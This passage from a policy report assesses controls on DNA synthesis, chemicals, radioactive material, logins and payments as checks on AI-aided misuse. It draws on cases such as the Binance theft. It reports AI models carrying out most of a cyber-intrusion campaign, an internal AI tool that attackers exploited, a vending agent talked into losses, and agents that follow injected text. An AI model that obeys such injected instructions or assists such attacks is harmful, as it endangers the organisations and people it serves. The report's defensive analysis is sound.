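Supplier screening fails if the buyer can make the DNA at home or in their own laboratory. Benchtop synthesizers let researchers do this without waiting for a delivery, and no outside company sees the sequence unless the machine sends it to one. The 2023 HHS guidance recommended that synthesizer manufacturers check their customers and make sure that sequences of concern are identified before the machine produces them. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from ASPR, the part of HHS responsible for emergency preparedness, summarises this guidance.

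The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines. NSTM-6 goes further and requires a new machine to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. When a manufacturer checks at the time of sale, it learns about the first buyer, but the machine may later change owners, or a dishonest employee may use it. Checking each job deals with both problems. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST must verify.

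Legitimate users will face some drawbacks. A laboratory with a poor connection may have to wait, and a drug company may not want to send unpublished designs to an outside screener. Encrypted screening, such as SecureDNA's, could ease the company's concern.

The rule doesn't restrict the many machines that laboratories already own. NSTM-6 encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back, but doesn't require it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that people could still misuse those machines. When HHS was drafting its 2023 guidance, several commenters said manufacturers would need to track each synthesizer throughout its life, which is hard to do once a machine changes hands. Because the new rule applies through federal funding, it doesn't stop a manufacturer from selling a less restricted model to a private buyer.

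Monrad and colleagues consider secure benchtop machines necessary for their 2030 goals, but they know of nobody who works on the problem full-time. It looks easier to solve now than after thousands more laboratories have bought machines without security controls.

### Laboratories for hire

A person with the right DNA still needs equipment and the skill to use it, but can hire both. Contract research organisations carry out experiments for a fee. Cloud laboratories use robots, staff or both to follow instructions sent over the internet. Biofoundries are automated facilities for engineering organisms. Most of their customers are companies and universities that want to save time or avoid buying expensive machines.

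The 2024 framework also treated cloud laboratories, contract research organisations, biofoundries and universities' shared facilities as DNA providers, so federally funded researchers could get synthetic DNA from such an organisation only if it screened for sequences of concern. The framework didn't create a general duty to review the experiments that customers requested. NSTM-6 likewise controls purchases of DNA and synthesizers, but doesn't specify what a laboratory should ask a customer who wants it to work with the DNA.

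Older laws cover some of this work. In the United States, a laboratory needs government authorisation to handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, whether for itself or for a customer, so a laboratory without authorisation would have to turn such a project down. The law is less helpful if the organism is not on the government's list, or if nobody at the laboratory recognises what the customer is trying to make.

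Laboratories for hire are in some ways better placed than DNA suppliers to notice misuse. A supplier sees a sequence and a short explanation, while a laboratory may see the experimental plan, the materials and the results. Its scientists can also ask why a customer wants a particular step. Laboratories would screen customers much as DNA suppliers do, by checking their identity, employer and purpose. The main drawback would be reduced confidentiality, since drug companies often hire outside laboratories for work they want to keep secret from competitors.

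Automation removes some of the people who might question a request. A laboratory run by AI agents, like the one in Shanghai that Turner described, could have software check each request and pass doubtful ones to a biologist, and it would automatically record its work in detail. But someone has to decide which requests are doubtful, and experimental plans have no equivalent of the DNA suppliers' shared database.

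Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on these laboratories, led by Janika Schmitt. It will also cover live pathogens and plasmids (small loops of DNA that scientists use to carry genes). Monrad and colleagues want better ways to report signs of misuse to the police, because a customer refused by one laboratory can go to another. Controls on laboratory services are roughly where DNA screening was in the 2000s, when companies had little shared guidance and mostly decided for themselves what to check.

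### Designs that nobody has seen before

Sequence screening works best when a dangerous order resembles something already in the database, but AI models for biology can design proteins that differ considerably from natural ones. In October 2025, a team that included Microsoft, IBBIS and several DNA companies reported that some screening tools had missed AI-designed sequences, and that improved tools flagged 97% of the harmful orders in a second test.

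The Washington think tank CSIS predicts in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that screening against lists will increasingly miss designs of this kind. It wants the government to plan a standard system that uses AI to recognise new and altered sequences. Such a system would use function-based screening, which assesses what a sequence would do instead of which organism it resembles. It could flag an unfamiliar protein as a likely toxin.

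Predicting whether a DNA sequence could cause harm is difficult. In 2010 a National Academies study concluded that scientists could not tell from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. AI has since become far better at predicting a protein's structure, which gives useful clues to its function. But a protein's effect on a person also depends on where it goes in the body and what else is present. A screening system that is too cautious will flag harmless proteins that look like toxins, including some that could become medicines.

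NIST has been developing tests that measure what different screening tools can detect, and Mehta and Hopkins report encouraging results. They expect standards based on capability to last longer than a fixed list, because the standard can stay the same while the tools improve. The tests will also need frequent additions, or suppliers could pass them with tools that recognise only older designs.

Another proposal is for AI models to mark the proteins they design. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a proof of concept from Google DeepMind that embeds a hidden pattern, or watermark, in AI-generated protein sequences and structures without making the proteins work less well. A supplier that found the watermark could tell that the design came from a participating AI model. If that model had good safeguards, the supplier might be more confident about the order, and investigators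 might later be able to trace it.

A watermark shows where a design came from, but not whether it is dangerous. A missing watermark shows even less, because natural proteins don't have one and neither do designs from models that don't add them. Someone running an open-weight model could choose one without watermarking. Watermarks might therefore help honest customers get their orders faster, but suppliers would still have to screen everything else.

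Short sequences are a separate problem. Esvelt objects that NSTM-6 leaves orders of fewer than 50 nucleotides unscreened, and Monrad and colleagues no longer consider screening gene-length orders sufficient on its own and want tools that can handle shorter pieces. But a lower threshold could cause many more false alarms, because laboratories buy enormous numbers of short pieces for routine work and a short sequence is more likely to also occur in harmless organisms.

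### Other ways to obtain a pathogen

Gronvall's broader criticism is that synthesis is only one route to a dangerous pathogen. Scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from a company, and pathogens exist in nature and in laboratory collections. A supplier's refusal would therefore not stop someone who could get the organism elsewhere. She supports screening as one measure among several.

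This criticism is weaker for viruses that can't be collected from nature, either because they no longer circulate, as with smallpox, or because they exist only as computer designs. Synthesis is close to a true chokepoint for these viruses, which include some of the agents that worry experts most. For a common bacterium, screening may do little more than close the most convenient route, and rules on who may hold or ship live samples are likely to be more useful.

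Gronvall would spend more on vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences against pandemics, while others would put more of the burden on AI companies. Vaccines and well-prepared hospitals work no matter how the attacker obtained the pathogen, and they also help in a natural epidemic. But they are slower and more expensive than checking an order, and people may fall ill before anyone can use them.

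## What have controls on chemicals and radioactive material achieved?

Instructions for making bombs, poisons and illegal drugs were available in books and on websites long before chatbots existed. Governments designed their controls on materials for offenders who could already find this information. If the controls worked then, they should keep much of their value now that AI makes the information easier to find and follow. Some are decades old, but researchers have measured the effects of only a few.

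### Licences for buyers

An explosives precursor is a chemical with ordinary uses that someone can also turn into an explosive. The European Union has restricted public access to some precursors since 2014. Stricter rules under Regulation 2019/1148 have applied since February 2021.

The European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019) summarises the EU's controls on these chemicals. Members of the public may not buy, possess or use a restricted precursor unless their country issues licences and has granted them one. Before granting a licence, officials consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker version or a substitute would do, and whether the applicant has a criminal record. Business customers don't need a licence, but the seller must ask for proof of identity, the company's registration details and the intended use, and judge whether that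 use suits the business. Sellers must keep this information for 18 months. They and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

AI could help a dishonest buyer describe a believable use, but it can't give the buyer a clean criminal record or a real company. The checks most likely to keep working as AI improves are those that an official or seller can make without relying on the buyer's own account.

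Countries can choose how strict to be. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists outright bans in 16 EU countries and licensing in eight others, some of which license only a few substances. A ban spares officials from judging applicants, but it excludes private individuals with a good reason to want the chemical.

The older rules had mixed results. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), the Commission reported that fewer precursors were on sale to the public and that countries were receiving more reports of suspicious transactions, disappearances and thefts. Reports could have increased because shops had become more alert or because more people were trying to buy. Attackers also kept using homemade explosives, which were used in about 40% of terrorist attacks in 2015 and 2016, according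 to a European Parliament committee report on *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2018).

The Commission also said that criminals were reportedly turning to countries with looser rules to find precursors, or to online sellers, who did not always apply the restrictions. Some countries had let people buy without a licence as long as the seller recorded the purchase, but the Commission concluded that this neither deterred criminals nor prevented them from buying. The 2019 regulation dropped that option.

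The European Commission was still evaluating the newer rules in November 2025, so it is too early to say whether they have done better. Overall numbers of attacks don't help much, because they include stabbings, arson and every other method. The Commission's *ProtectEU* (2026) reports that terrorist incidents in the EU rose from 57 in 2019 to 120 in 2023, then fell to 58 in 2024. It also warns that people are using generative AI to write attack manuals, but does not estimate how many attacks this has made possible.

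### Security at chemical sites

The United States concentrated on sites that hold dangerous chemicals. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which began in 2007, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) identified high-risk sites and required them to meet 18 security standards. These covered fences, access to restricted areas, computer security and background checks on staff. By 2023, about 3,200 of roughly 45,000 US chemical sites counted as high-risk. Inspectors were supposed to visit each of these every two years and could order a site to fix any problems they found.

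The programme's legal authority expired on July 28, 2023. Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported that the House had voted 409–1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate. More than three years later, Congress had not revived it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the consequences in *Chemical Security* (September 2026).

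Sites now decide for themselves how much security they need. CISA, the DHS agency that ran CFATS, can no longer inspect them or require them to report which chemicals they hold. It offers free advice and training through a voluntary programme called ChemLock, but it has cut most on-site assessments. The number of active staff directly supporting chemical security fell from 214 to 52 between September 2024 and September 2025.

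Nobody knows how much the lapse has increased the risk. CISA told GAO that it had not assessed the effects, and GAO could not analyse the old inspection records because CISA no longer keeps them in a usable form. Most of the evidence is the opinion of officials and companies rather than a comparison of thefts and security failures before and after the lapse. Those officials and companies agree that the biggest loss was the vetting of staff and visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist.

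That vetting covered about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist, or roughly one in 38,000. It cost the government about $500,000 a year for eight years, or around $300,000 per match, not counting what companies spent. It is hard to judge whether this was good value. There were few matches, and being on the watchlist doesn't prove that someone was planning an attack. But the vetting may also have deterred people who expected to fail it from applying for jobs at these sites, and the count would not include them.

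Companies can't replace the vetting because they have no access to the watchlist. GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer voluntary vetting, but DHS refused in August 2026, citing legal and privacy problems and a lack of resources. A voluntary scheme would cost less than reviving CFATS, though the most careless sites would be the least likely to join.

### Treaty lists and inspectors

The 193 member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, have promised not to make, keep or use chemical weapons, and to criminalize these acts for people under their jurisdiction. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Members declare the plants that make or use listed chemicals in significant amounts, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit some of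 these plants to check the declarations.

The ban covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. A new substance is therefore illegal from the start, although inspectors may not be looking for it. The lists mainly determine what governments must declare. Members can amend them, and first did so in 2019, after attackers in the English city of Salisbury had used a nerve agent from an unlisted family.

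The Chemical Weapons Convention's clearest achievement is disarmament. In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Inspectors could verify this because the stockpiles were large and governments had agreed to show them. Cheating by a government has proved harder to stop. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over a declared arsenal, but OPCW investigators later blamed its forces for several further chemical attacks. Members can demand a short-notice inspection of any site they suspect, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

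Inspectors visit declared factories and have little chance of finding a lone attacker's private workshop. The treaty helps indirectly, through the export controls that Anderljung and Hazell cite. No study seems to have measured how many individuals these controls have stopped.

### A sudden cut in supply

The best measurement of the effect of controlling materials comes from illegal drugs, where there are enough users, arrests and hospital visits to show a change. In May 1995, the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that may have supplied more than half of the country's methamphetamine precursors. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) studied the effects of the shutdown in *The War on Drugs*.

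The study compared the months before and after the shutdown. Price and purity data came from the agency's records of drugs it had bought or seized, and most of the other data came from California, where the drug was especially common. The study had no randomly chosen comparison group, but the shutdown was abrupt and several independent sets of records changed sharply at the same time, so coincidence is unlikely to explain the changes.

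| Measure | Change after the shutdown | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its earlier level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell 35% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
| Arrests for serious methamphetamine offences | Fell 50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |

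Use of the drug among people arrested for any offence also fell by 55%. However, Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property crime or violence.

These are large effects for the closure of two companies. If hospital admissions climbed back steadily over the 18 months, the shutdown prevented the equivalent of about four and a half months of admissions. In *It's hard to change a market*, the security writer Shostack quotes the study's explanation that a few suppliers had dominated the market. Dobkin and Nicosia doubted that the government could do the same for cocaine or heroin, whose supply is less centralised. The benefit was temporary even in their case, which closely fits the definition of a chokepoint.

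The different recovery times also matter for judging other controls. Judged by price alone, the operation would have looked like a failure after four months, even though the drug was still weaker than before and fewer people were going to hospital. Early results can also make a control look more successful than it is. The methamphetamine market took up to 18 months to recover, so four months of figures on the phishing service Tycoon 2FA aren't enough to tell whether its customers moved elsewhere.

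### Where the drug makers went

American states later restricted sales of medicines that people could use to make methamphetamine. Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, could compare states with restrictions to states that had not yet introduced them. The restrictions reduced the number of drug laboratories in a state by 36%, but the researchers found no evidence that people used less methamphetamine.

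Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker reached a similar conclusion about laws that required a prescription for these medicines. They found that such laws can reduce the number of small laboratories but probably don't reduce use much, because production may move out of state. They found no effect on the drug's price, as one would expect if other producers had replaced the lost supply.

The restrictions are still useful despite this displacement. Home laboratories can catch fire and poison the people who live near them, so a town benefits when they close even if the drug arrives from elsewhere. D'Este, an economist at the University of Warwick, argues that the sales restrictions also reduced drug abuse and related crime. D'Este estimates that a 10% fall in the number of laboratories reduced crime by 2% to 3%. At that rate, a 36% fall would mean roughly 7% to 11% less crime. The studies' findings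 are consistent that the restrictions closed laboratories but differ on how far the benefits spread.

Producers can also switch chemicals. The EU is revising its rules on drug precursors because changes in the drug market have made the existing ones less effective, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors* (2026). The new rules would ban "designer precursors" (substitutes not on the current lists) and require online marketplaces to check a seller's authorisation before publishing a listing. Two European Parliament committees backed the proposal by 85 votes to four in November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026). AI could speed up the search for substitutes, which would make a fixed list go out of date faster.

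Controls on materials might well remain effective for longer against attackers than they did against drug producers. A drug producer who loses a supplier has money, contacts and a strong reason to keep looking, and once a few producers find a new source, they can supply everyone else. A lone attacker has no such market to rely on, and may give up or attract attention while searching.

Failing to stop an attack has worse consequences than failing to stop drug production, however. Halving the supply of a drug for a few months prevents much harm even if the supply later recovers. But if an attacker takes four months to find another supplier, the control has prevented nothing unless someone uses that time to find the attacker.

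### Licences for radioactive material

Hospitals, factories and researchers use radioactive material to treat cancer, inspect metal parts and sterilise equipment. The main fear is a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency ranks radioactive sources in five categories by how much harm they could do, and considers the top three dangerous. Buyers in the United States need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state it has authorised to issue one.

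A licensing system has to check that applicants are legitimate and, later, that the licences buyers show to sellers are valid. GAO has tested the American system by applying for licences on behalf of invented companies. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports that regulators turned away two of three such companies but approved the third. Both refusals resulted from an official's questions during a site visit. AI can help someone fill in a convincing application, but it is much less help when an inspector visits an empty building.

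Since 2019, the NRC has strengthened the first of these checks by requiring officials to visit every unknown applicant in person and ask how the applicant would keep the material secure. GAO considers that recommendation fulfilled.

Reform of the second check has stalled. NRC staff drafted a rule that would have made sellers confirm more buyers' licences with the regulator before handing over material. The rule did not go ahead because the commissioners split 2–2 in March 2024, and the NRC had not changed its position by March 2026. It has reminded licence holders of their existing duties to verify licences. A bill introduced in Congress in February 2025, H.R. 1636, would require stronger checks, but GAO found that it had not advanced a year later. Confirming a licence can take as little as a telephone call, so the burden on honest buyers looks small compared with the harm a dirty bomb could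 do.

The NRC is also rewriting its security rules for the two most dangerous categories. It published *Modernizing Requirements Relating to the Physical Protection* (2026) in April, and a Nuclear Innovation Alliance timeline (2026) gives March 31, 2027 as the planned date for the final version. This is separate from the stalled rule, which dealt with the third category.

No terrorist is publicly known to have set off a dirty bomb. The licensing system may be part of the reason, but so may the danger of handling the material and the ease of other kinds of attack. With no known attacks to count, undercover tests are among the few direct ways to find out whether the controls work.

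### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

Two explosions in 2025 involved people who had consulted AI chatbots. On January 1, a truck blew up outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, a serving American soldier, shot himself just before the explosion, and seven other people suffered minor injuries.

Las Vegas police announced six days later that he had used ChatGPT while preparing. He had asked it about explosives and the law on buying some of what he wanted. Sheriff Kevin McMahill said it was the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI said the chatbot had provided information already on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activity.

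The police showed that he had used AI, but they didn't show that he needed it. He had served in the army's special forces, so he was far from a novice, and a police investigation can't measure how much AI helped him.

Controls on materials did little to stop him because he used consumer goods that he could buy legally. CFATS, which had already lapsed, would probably have made no difference because its purpose was to protect stocks at high-risk sites. The United States requires permits for many explosives but, unlike the EU, has no general ban on selling precursors to the public.

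On May 17, a 25-year-old man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. A federal criminal complaint filed against a second man in June described AI chat records showing that the bomber had researched how to make powerful explosions. The complaint included these records as evidence of his preparation and contained no finding that the chatbot had made the attack possible. Prosecutors said the second man had his own explosives instructions, so the pair apparently had another source of information.

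Prosecutors also accused the second man of supplying the bomber with a precursor. The accused man died in custody later that month, before a court could test the allegations. If they were true, the attack depended on a material that someone had to buy and send, so a seller had a chance to intervene. No federal rule required a private buyer to obtain a licence for it. Under EU rules, a private buyer of a restricted precursor would have had to find a country that issued licences and convince an official there that he needed it.

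## How far do login and access checks hold back AI-aided cyberattacks?

A cyberattack requires no chemical or DNA that a supplier could refuse to sell, and AI can do much of the work, so the target is responsible for most of the remaining controls. An attacker still has to get into an account, gain enough privileges (permissions to see or change things inside the system) to do damage, and finish before anyone notices.

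### Which stages of an attack does AI make cheaper?

An attack on a company usually starts with research on the target. The attacker then has to get in, stay hidden, reach the valuable parts of the network and steal or destroy something. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), by Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind, looks for the stages where AI would save attackers the most effort. The team analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and Google's records of past incidents, and asked experts to estimate the relative effort each stage of some historical attacks had taken. Automating a stage that already takes almost no effort changes little, but automating one that takes a skilled person weeks could let many more people attack.

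The DeepMind team found that existing tests of AI models paid too little attention to avoiding detection and keeping access over time, both of which take a lot of expert labour. It also judged that the models of early 2025 were unlikely to give attackers a breakthrough by themselves.

That second finding is out of date. Claude Mythos Preview has since completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a test from the UK government's AI Security Institute. This shows that a model can link the stages together without a person directing each one. But the simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence that it could finish before a real security team noticed.

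Reports of real attacks support the same conclusion. In November 2025 Anthropic described a campaign against about 30 organisations by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported credentials that didn't work. *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (이, 2026), a column by the Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook, mentions a case Google disclosed in September 2026. An attacker who had already broken into a cloud system used AI to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours.

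AI companies can report only the attackers they catch, so these cases may not be typical. Still, the cases suggest that AI saves attackers a good deal of time once they are inside. In the Google case, a company that read its security alerts the next morning would have been too late to stop the attack.

### Logins that a fake website can't steal

A phishing-resistant login uses a physical key, or a similar code stored on a phone or computer, that responds only to the real website. An employee fooled by a fake message still can't give the login away by typing it into the wrong page. This is a good control against AI-written phishing because it works equally well however convincing the message is.

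Some of the best evidence comes from a 2019 study by Google and two American universities. Codes sent by text message stopped all automated attacks on accounts, 96% of mass phishing attacks and 76% of attacks aimed at particular people. Security keys stopped all three kinds. People who choose to use a key are probably more careful than average, which may make keys look more effective than they are. The study is older than today's AI models, but a key's advantage doesn't depend on the user spotting a fake, so better fakes shouldn't weaken it much.

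Extra login steps also shut out honest people. In one of Google's experiments, 38% of users didn't have their phone with them when they needed it. Companies therefore need a way to restore access, and criminals can try to deceive the staff who do it. Marks & Spencer, a British retailer, estimated that a 2025 attack that began with impersonation would cost it about £300 million in profit. If a company buys security keys for everyone but its help desk will replace them after a friendly phone call, attackers can target the help desk instead.

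A key also protects less once an attacker controls a computer the employee has already logged in on. The damage then depends mainly on what that employee has permission to do.

### Least privilege, patching and vetting

Under least privilege, each person and program gets only the access their work requires. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 employees can move customers' money. An attacker who takes over one account at random has a 2% chance of reaching the money, compared with 100% if everyone had access. But attackers don't choose at random, and when few people have access, attackers can focus on those few. No one seems to have a good measure of how much least privilege reduces losses across companies. Least privilege also slows people down, because staff have to ask for access when their work changes, and managers who tire of the requests may grant too much.

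Patching means installing a software maker's fix for a known flaw. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, although Microsoft had released a fix for current versions of Windows two months earlier. The same delay would be more dangerous now. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw after the release of a fix in 2018–19, but five days in 2023. Most of that fall came before AI could help much, and AI will probably shorten the time further by helping attackers work out the flaw from the fix.

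Patching quickly has its own risks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals and power companies have good reason to test an update before installing it, so they may need to isolate a vulnerable system during testing. Patching also can't help with a flaw that only the attacker knows about, which is why AI companies give some defenders early access to their best models.

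Staff vetting is meant to stop people from obtaining credentials by getting hired. In 2024 KnowBe4, an American security training company, hired a software engineer who turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen identity and a photo altered with AI. He had passed four video interviews and a background check. KnowBe4 noticed suspicious activity on his new laptop soon after it arrived and cut off his access before he could take anything. The limits on his access as a new employee also helped protect the company. Meeting new staff in person would be harder to defeat, but it is expensive for a company that hires worldwide.

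Vetting is also a poor predictor of what people will do later. In 2025 criminals bribed overseas support contractors for Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, to copy the details of nearly 70,000 customers. The contractors were real people who needed to see some customer records. Limiting how many records each of them could open would have helped more than another background check.

### The Binance theft

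On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Two days later, the FBI blamed North Korea (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). The US Secret Service also blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies it. If the FBI is right, the thieves had government backing and could prepare for months, which a control that only wears down ordinary criminals would not prevent.

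The day after the theft, Binance said in its *Security Incident Update* that it had found no evidence that anyone had obtained its private keys, the secret codes that control a cryptocurrency wallet. The thieves had instead used an engineer's access to submit withdrawals through Binance's own systems, so this was more a theft of credentials and privileges than a failure of the cryptography.

Binance released a longer report on November 3. The table follows two summaries of it, Constantin's (2026) *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* and Reuters' *Binance* in The Jerusalem Post. The last column lists checks that might have helped, some of which Binance may already have had.

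| Date in 2026 | What the attackers gained | What might have interrupted them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June | Control of one wallet engineer's computer, and knowledge of the team | Allowing only approved software on work computers |
| September | Control of a second engineer's computer, after fake job interviews | Keeping outsiders' code off work computers |
| October 20 | Control of two wallet developers' systems, with help from an internal AI tool | Narrower permissions for the second engineer and the AI tool |
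| October 29 | Withdrawals, using one developer's computer and the other's credentials | Approval from outside the team, and a limit on withdrawals |

Binance detected the June infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. That was the right response, but the attackers had already learned something about who worked on the wallets. A person familiar with the theft told Reuters that only a limited number of engineers had direct access to the wallets. Least privilege had reduced the number of useful targets, but by September the attackers had a good idea of who those engineers were.

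The attackers also had plenty of time. EconoTimes' *SEAL Dates Binance Intrusion to September, About Eight Weeks Before Breach* (2026) reports that Security Alliance, a group that investigates cryptocurrency thefts, says they gained access to Binance's systems in September. They controlled the two developers' systems for nine days before the theft. Once it began, they emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency in four minutes and were still taking other cryptocurrencies nearly four hours later, while Binance was trying to suspend withdrawals. Faster detection would have helped far more during the nine days before the theft than during the four minutes it took to empty those wallets.

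Requiring a second person to approve a transfer of this size could help, but how much depends on who that person is. The thieves already controlled two developers' systems, so if one developer had needed the other's approval, the thieves might have been able to give it themselves. Earlier, in February 2025, thieves whom the FBI also linked to TraderTraitor took about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, even though several people had to approve the transfer. An approver is more likely to catch a theft if they work in a different team and check the amount and destination on a separate device.

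A limit on withdrawals doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. If Binance's systems had allowed no more than $100 million an hour without further checks, and the thieves had been unable to change that rule, they could have taken at most $400 million in four hours, or about 6% of the actual loss. But customers sometimes want to withdraw very large sums, especially in a panic, and making them wait may make the panic worse.

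By November 3, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, reports that the company has also rebuilt systems and retired credentials linked to the affected engineers.

### Was the AI tool the only novelty?

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element of the hack was the attackers' use of Binance's internal AI tool. He said the rest combined deception, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and that none of it required an AI model.

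Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, gave a different explanation, that AI is "making hacking so much easier now" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). That may be true in general, but it isn't evidence about this theft, and it makes the loss sound harder to avoid. Because Binance's defences were so strong, Lee thought the thieves had probably used AI hacking tools, but acknowledged that nobody had confirmed it. Lee's inference is weak, given how much TraderTraitor had allegedly stolen from Bybit by deceiving people. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, more cautiously predicts that AI will soon make thefts like this worse.

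Segal's account fits the known facts best. But the thieves could have used AI even if they didn't need it, for example to write a recruiter's messages or invent a company, and the victim would have seen no difference. It is unclear how much the internal tool contributed. If the second engineer's computer already had enough access to reach the wallet developers, the tool may only have saved the thieves some time. If the tool had access that the engineer lacked, it was the most important failure in the case.

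Segal's company sells a system that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but most of his advice is free to follow. He doubts that anyone can reliably recognise a fake interview, and recommends running strangers' code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. He says this "removes the entire attack". It might have blocked the method used in September, but Binance says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026, so the attackers would probably have tried another method.

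Segal also wants companies to promise in advance that they won't punish employees who report a suspected fake job interview, because reporting one means admitting to looking for another job. He has no evidence that fear of punishment delayed a report at Binance, but companies would give up almost nothing by making the promise, and an early warning in September would have given Binance weeks to act.

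### Credentials held by AI agents

An AI agent that answers email or fixes software needs credentials. If it has an administrator's login, anyone who gains control of the agent gains an administrator's privileges. An attacker may not need to steal the login, since an agent can mistake text in a document for an instruction from its employer. Lee points out that the company therefore has to check whether it authorised what the agent is doing, as well as who has logged in.

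*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a harmless example in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine and employees talked it into steep discounts. At the *Wall Street Journal*, a later version lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Nobody had to break into anything, because the agent already had permission to set prices. A rule in the shop's software against selling below cost would have prevented many of the losses, however persuasive the customers were.

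Lee recommends the same approach for company systems. An agent that summarises documents doesn't need to send them anywhere, so its credentials shouldn't allow it to. Permission to read a record should be separate from permission to change it, and permission to draft a message should be separate from permission to send it. Telling the agent to ignore outsiders' instructions is less reliable, because it may still follow them.

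Someone also has to be responsible for each credential. If an engineer sets up an agent and then leaves the company, the agent may keep its access after everyone has forgotten why it was granted. Naming an owner and setting an expiry date for every credential would reduce this risk. Lee recommends that companies record what an agent reads and does and who approved its important actions, and that they be able to cut off its access immediately. The records need protection too, because they can contain personal data and trade secrets.

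The law is less clear about who should do all this. The EU's AI Act divides duties among the company that makes the model, the one that builds the agent and the one that uses it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make it harder for these companies to get the information they need about one another's work. For instance, the model's maker can't see which systems a customer has connected, and the customer may not know how the model behaves in difficult conditions. Many agents also fall outside the Act's high-risk category, which carries most of its duties. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

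Korean data protection law is simpler on this point. According to Lee, a company that hires an outside AI provider to process personal data must still protect the data and supervise the provider. The duty therefore falls on the organisation that issues the credentials and can narrow or cancel them.

Human approval is harder to apply to agents than to employees, because an agent may take hundreds of actions a day and a person approving them all will soon stop reading the requests. Companies can require approval only for the few actions that are hard or impossible to undo. For example, an accounts agent could prepare every invoice payment by itself but lack the credentials to release the money.

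## How much do money and accomplices still limit offenders?

After an accountant pays a fake invoice, the fraudster still has to withdraw the money, or move it somewhere safer, before the bank or the police freeze it. Extortionists and sellers of fake goods have much the same problem, because their payments usually go through a bank, a card network or a cryptocurrency exchange, any of which can refuse them.

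### Three banks behind most of the spam

In the best-known study of this chokepoint, *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed the trade in spam-advertised goods from the email to the parcel. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the sites automatically and grouped them by the business behind each one. They then placed more than 100 orders, mostly for medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. In one example, a Russian company had registered the shop's web address, the server was in Brazil, a bank in Azerbaijan took the payment, and the pills arrived from India ten days later.

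Sellers could easily replace most of these suppliers. A new web address could cost less than a dollar, and there were thousands of hosting companies. Banks were much harder to replace. The 76 orders with usable payment details went through only 13 banks, and three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. A seller that lost its bank needed days or weeks to arrange another, because few banks knowingly accept such risky customers.

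Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American card issuers refuse certain payments to banks on a blacklist. Investigators could make a few test purchases and update the list faster than sellers could open new accounts.

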